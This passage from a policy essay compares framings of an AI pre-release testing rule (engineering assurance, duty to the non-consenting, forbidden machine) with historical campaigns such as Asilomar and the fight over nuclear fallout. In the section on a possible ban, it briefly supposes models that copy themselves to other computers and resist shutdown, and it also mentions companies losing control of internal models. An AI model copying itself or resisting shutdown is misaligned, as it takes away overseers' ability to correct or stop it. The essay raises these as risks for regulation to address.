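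Some of the conditions for a similar split exist in AI. A survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only modest differences between left and right over whether governments or companies should set the rules. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. The most worried people, whom a movement would recruit first, may therefore be the easiest to divide by party. A reader responding to Transformer recommends appealing to conservatives' own concerns, such as losing the chance to get ahead through hard work.

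### Experts and evidence

Leicht's preference for expert advocacy resembles the biologists' approach at Asilomar, which worked partly because the health officials who adopted the scientists' rules also controlled most of their funding. No funder has similar control over the companies developing AI.

An expert process can also leave out the question that matters most to critics. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state policy committees, found that industry had disproportionate influence and that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and its dangers as something to reduce. The reports largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. The organizers of Asilomar similarly left out biological weapons.

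The psychologist Michael Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible, no matter who leads. When they do moralize, he thinks they should revise their moral claims in light of evidence about harm and benefit. He objects to moral rules that ignore consequences because they can't be refuted. He points out that in many countries most people have condemned homosexuality as an abomination, and such a rule gives them no reason to reconsider.

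The campaign against nuclear fallout supports the second part of Inzlicht's advice. Linus Pauling made a moral claim about a measurable harm, and the treaty that followed addressed that harm. The first part is harder to defend, since a campaign without moral language might never have persuaded thousands of scientists to sign a petition. Campaigners also can't control whether people come to hold a belief as a moral conviction. In the message experiments, even arguments about harmful consequences increased moral conviction.

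In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Inzlicht's former student Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) worries about critics who withdraw. She wants them to stay and get their facts right, because companies can easily dismiss an inaccurate criticism, but she doesn't want them to stop moralizing. This is good advice for critics, but it puts the burden on people with much less power than the companies, and the companies may not want to listen.

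### One testing rule under three frames

Suppose a legislature wants companies to test powerful models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Supporters could present the requirement as ordinary engineering, as a duty to people who never agreed to the risk, or as a ban on a kind of machine nobody should build. The table gives the likely results of each framing.

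| | Engineering assurance | Duty to people who never consented | Forbidden machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule it invites | Standard tests with a pass mark | Developers must justify the risk to outsiders and pay for harm | Nobody may build or keep a model with certain abilities |
| Who joins | Technical experts, some developers | Parents, workers, religious groups | Supporters of a pause, people opposed in principle |
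| Who objects | Critics who want to ask whether to build it at all | Companies facing lawsuits and open-ended duties | Developers, users, security officials |
| How it ages | Badly, unless someone updates the tests | The duty lasts, but its meaning is disputed | Depends on how the law defines the machine |

The engineering assurance frame leads to the most precise rule and the easiest one to revise, but the rule quickly becomes outdated if nobody revises it. Suppose testing delays each release by three months, at a cost of $3 billion in lost benefits, and 1 model in 100 would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage. Tests that catch 80% of the dangerous models prevent an average of $8 billion of damage per release. If new capabilities halve the catch rate every six months, that benefit falls to $4 billion after six months and $2 billion after a year. Companies could then truthfully say that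 the tests cost more than they saved, although the models would be as dangerous as before.

A rule about release also misses risks that arise earlier. Leicht notes that keeping advanced models inside the companies that develop them can look like a victory for safety and still be counterproductive. Someone could steal such a model, or the company could lose control of it, before any release test.

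AI safety can be framed as a duty to people who never consented to the risk. Pauling used this argument against fallout, and it would cover even a model that a company uses only internally. It also shifts the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* describes scholars who would start by asking what evidence of benefit justifies the spread of AI, much as regulators ask whether a new drug works. But nobody can obtain consent from eight billion people, so the argument taken literally would prohibit every risky model. A practical law would need to set an acceptable level of risk, which would again require engineers. Without a set level, companies could complain, as critics of the American radiation rules did, that nobody could tell when they had done enough.

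When advanced AI is framed as a forbidden machine, tests serve to identify illegal models, and passing one matters little to someone who thinks the whole project is wrong. The effect of a ban then depends on how it defines the forbidden models. A ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would now cover many ordinary products. A ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers and resist being shut down would last longer, because those abilities stay dangerous however developers produce them. But many dangerous abilities are also useful. A ban on models that find security flaws in software would take them away from the people who repair the flaws, and researchers may need to build a dangerous model to learn how to control it.

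The frames can be combined. A law could impose a safety duty, use tests to define it, and ban a few AI abilities outright. The order in which campaigners present the frames still matters, because people who joined to get a machine banned may see a change to a test's pass mark as a betrayal.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

When the first rotavirus vaccine turned out to injure some babies, officials could stop its use and wait for a safer one. If an AI system caused an irreversible catastrophe, regulators would have no chance to learn from it. Some members of Germany's ethics commission made this argument about nuclear reactors. They exaggerated, since countries survived Chernobyl and Fukushima and learned from both, but the argument would be literally true of human extinction. This strengthens the case for a rigid rule, especially where the risk estimates come from companies that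 want to release the model. How much weight the argument deserves depends on the probability of such a catastrophe, which experts dispute.

The speed of AI development is an argument against rigid rules. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research had been law for 26 years before scientists could keep an embryo alive for nearly 14 days, while a limit on AI may become outdated within months. An outdated limit could be worse than having none if it reassured people about models it no longer covered. It is easier to defend fixing a law's aim, such as never releasing a model that could help kill millions, than fixing the tests used to apply it.

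Restraint by only some countries may help less with AI than it did with nuclear testing. When the superpowers stopped testing bombs in the air, fallout declined even though France and China continued. But if one country's uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, restraint elsewhere might only postpone the disaster. PauseAI therefore wants a binding treaty with verification, though a training run is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion.

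Countries sometimes show restraint despite their rivalries. Harrison points out that Sweden abandoned a nuclear weapons programme it could have completed, and that Kazakhstan gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. But Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of either decision by at most 15 percentage points, and American money and technical help mattered in Kazakhstan.

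People are also already using AI. European shoppers gave up almost nothing when supermarkets removed GM ingredients, but *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a Social Change Lab researcher, observed that people were more infatuated with their AI tools than afraid of them. That attachment is a serious obstacle to banning existing products but a smaller one to testing new ones, since testing takes away nothing people already have. Testing does delay improvements, and patients waiting for a treatment that a better model might help discover would have reason to object.

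The developers also make moral claims. OpenAI's charter promises AI that benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause development. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that sorting the companies into good and bad is a mistake, because they are all in the same race. But Harrison warns that disruptive protest could alienate safety researchers inside the companies, allies that crop protesters never had at Monsanto. These researchers often know what a test would miss.

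A company that says it acts for humanity has little excuse for refusing outside tests, so its moral claims can help a campaign. Those claims can also persuade legislators that outside rules are unnecessary, as some biologists in the 1970s hoped their own caution would.
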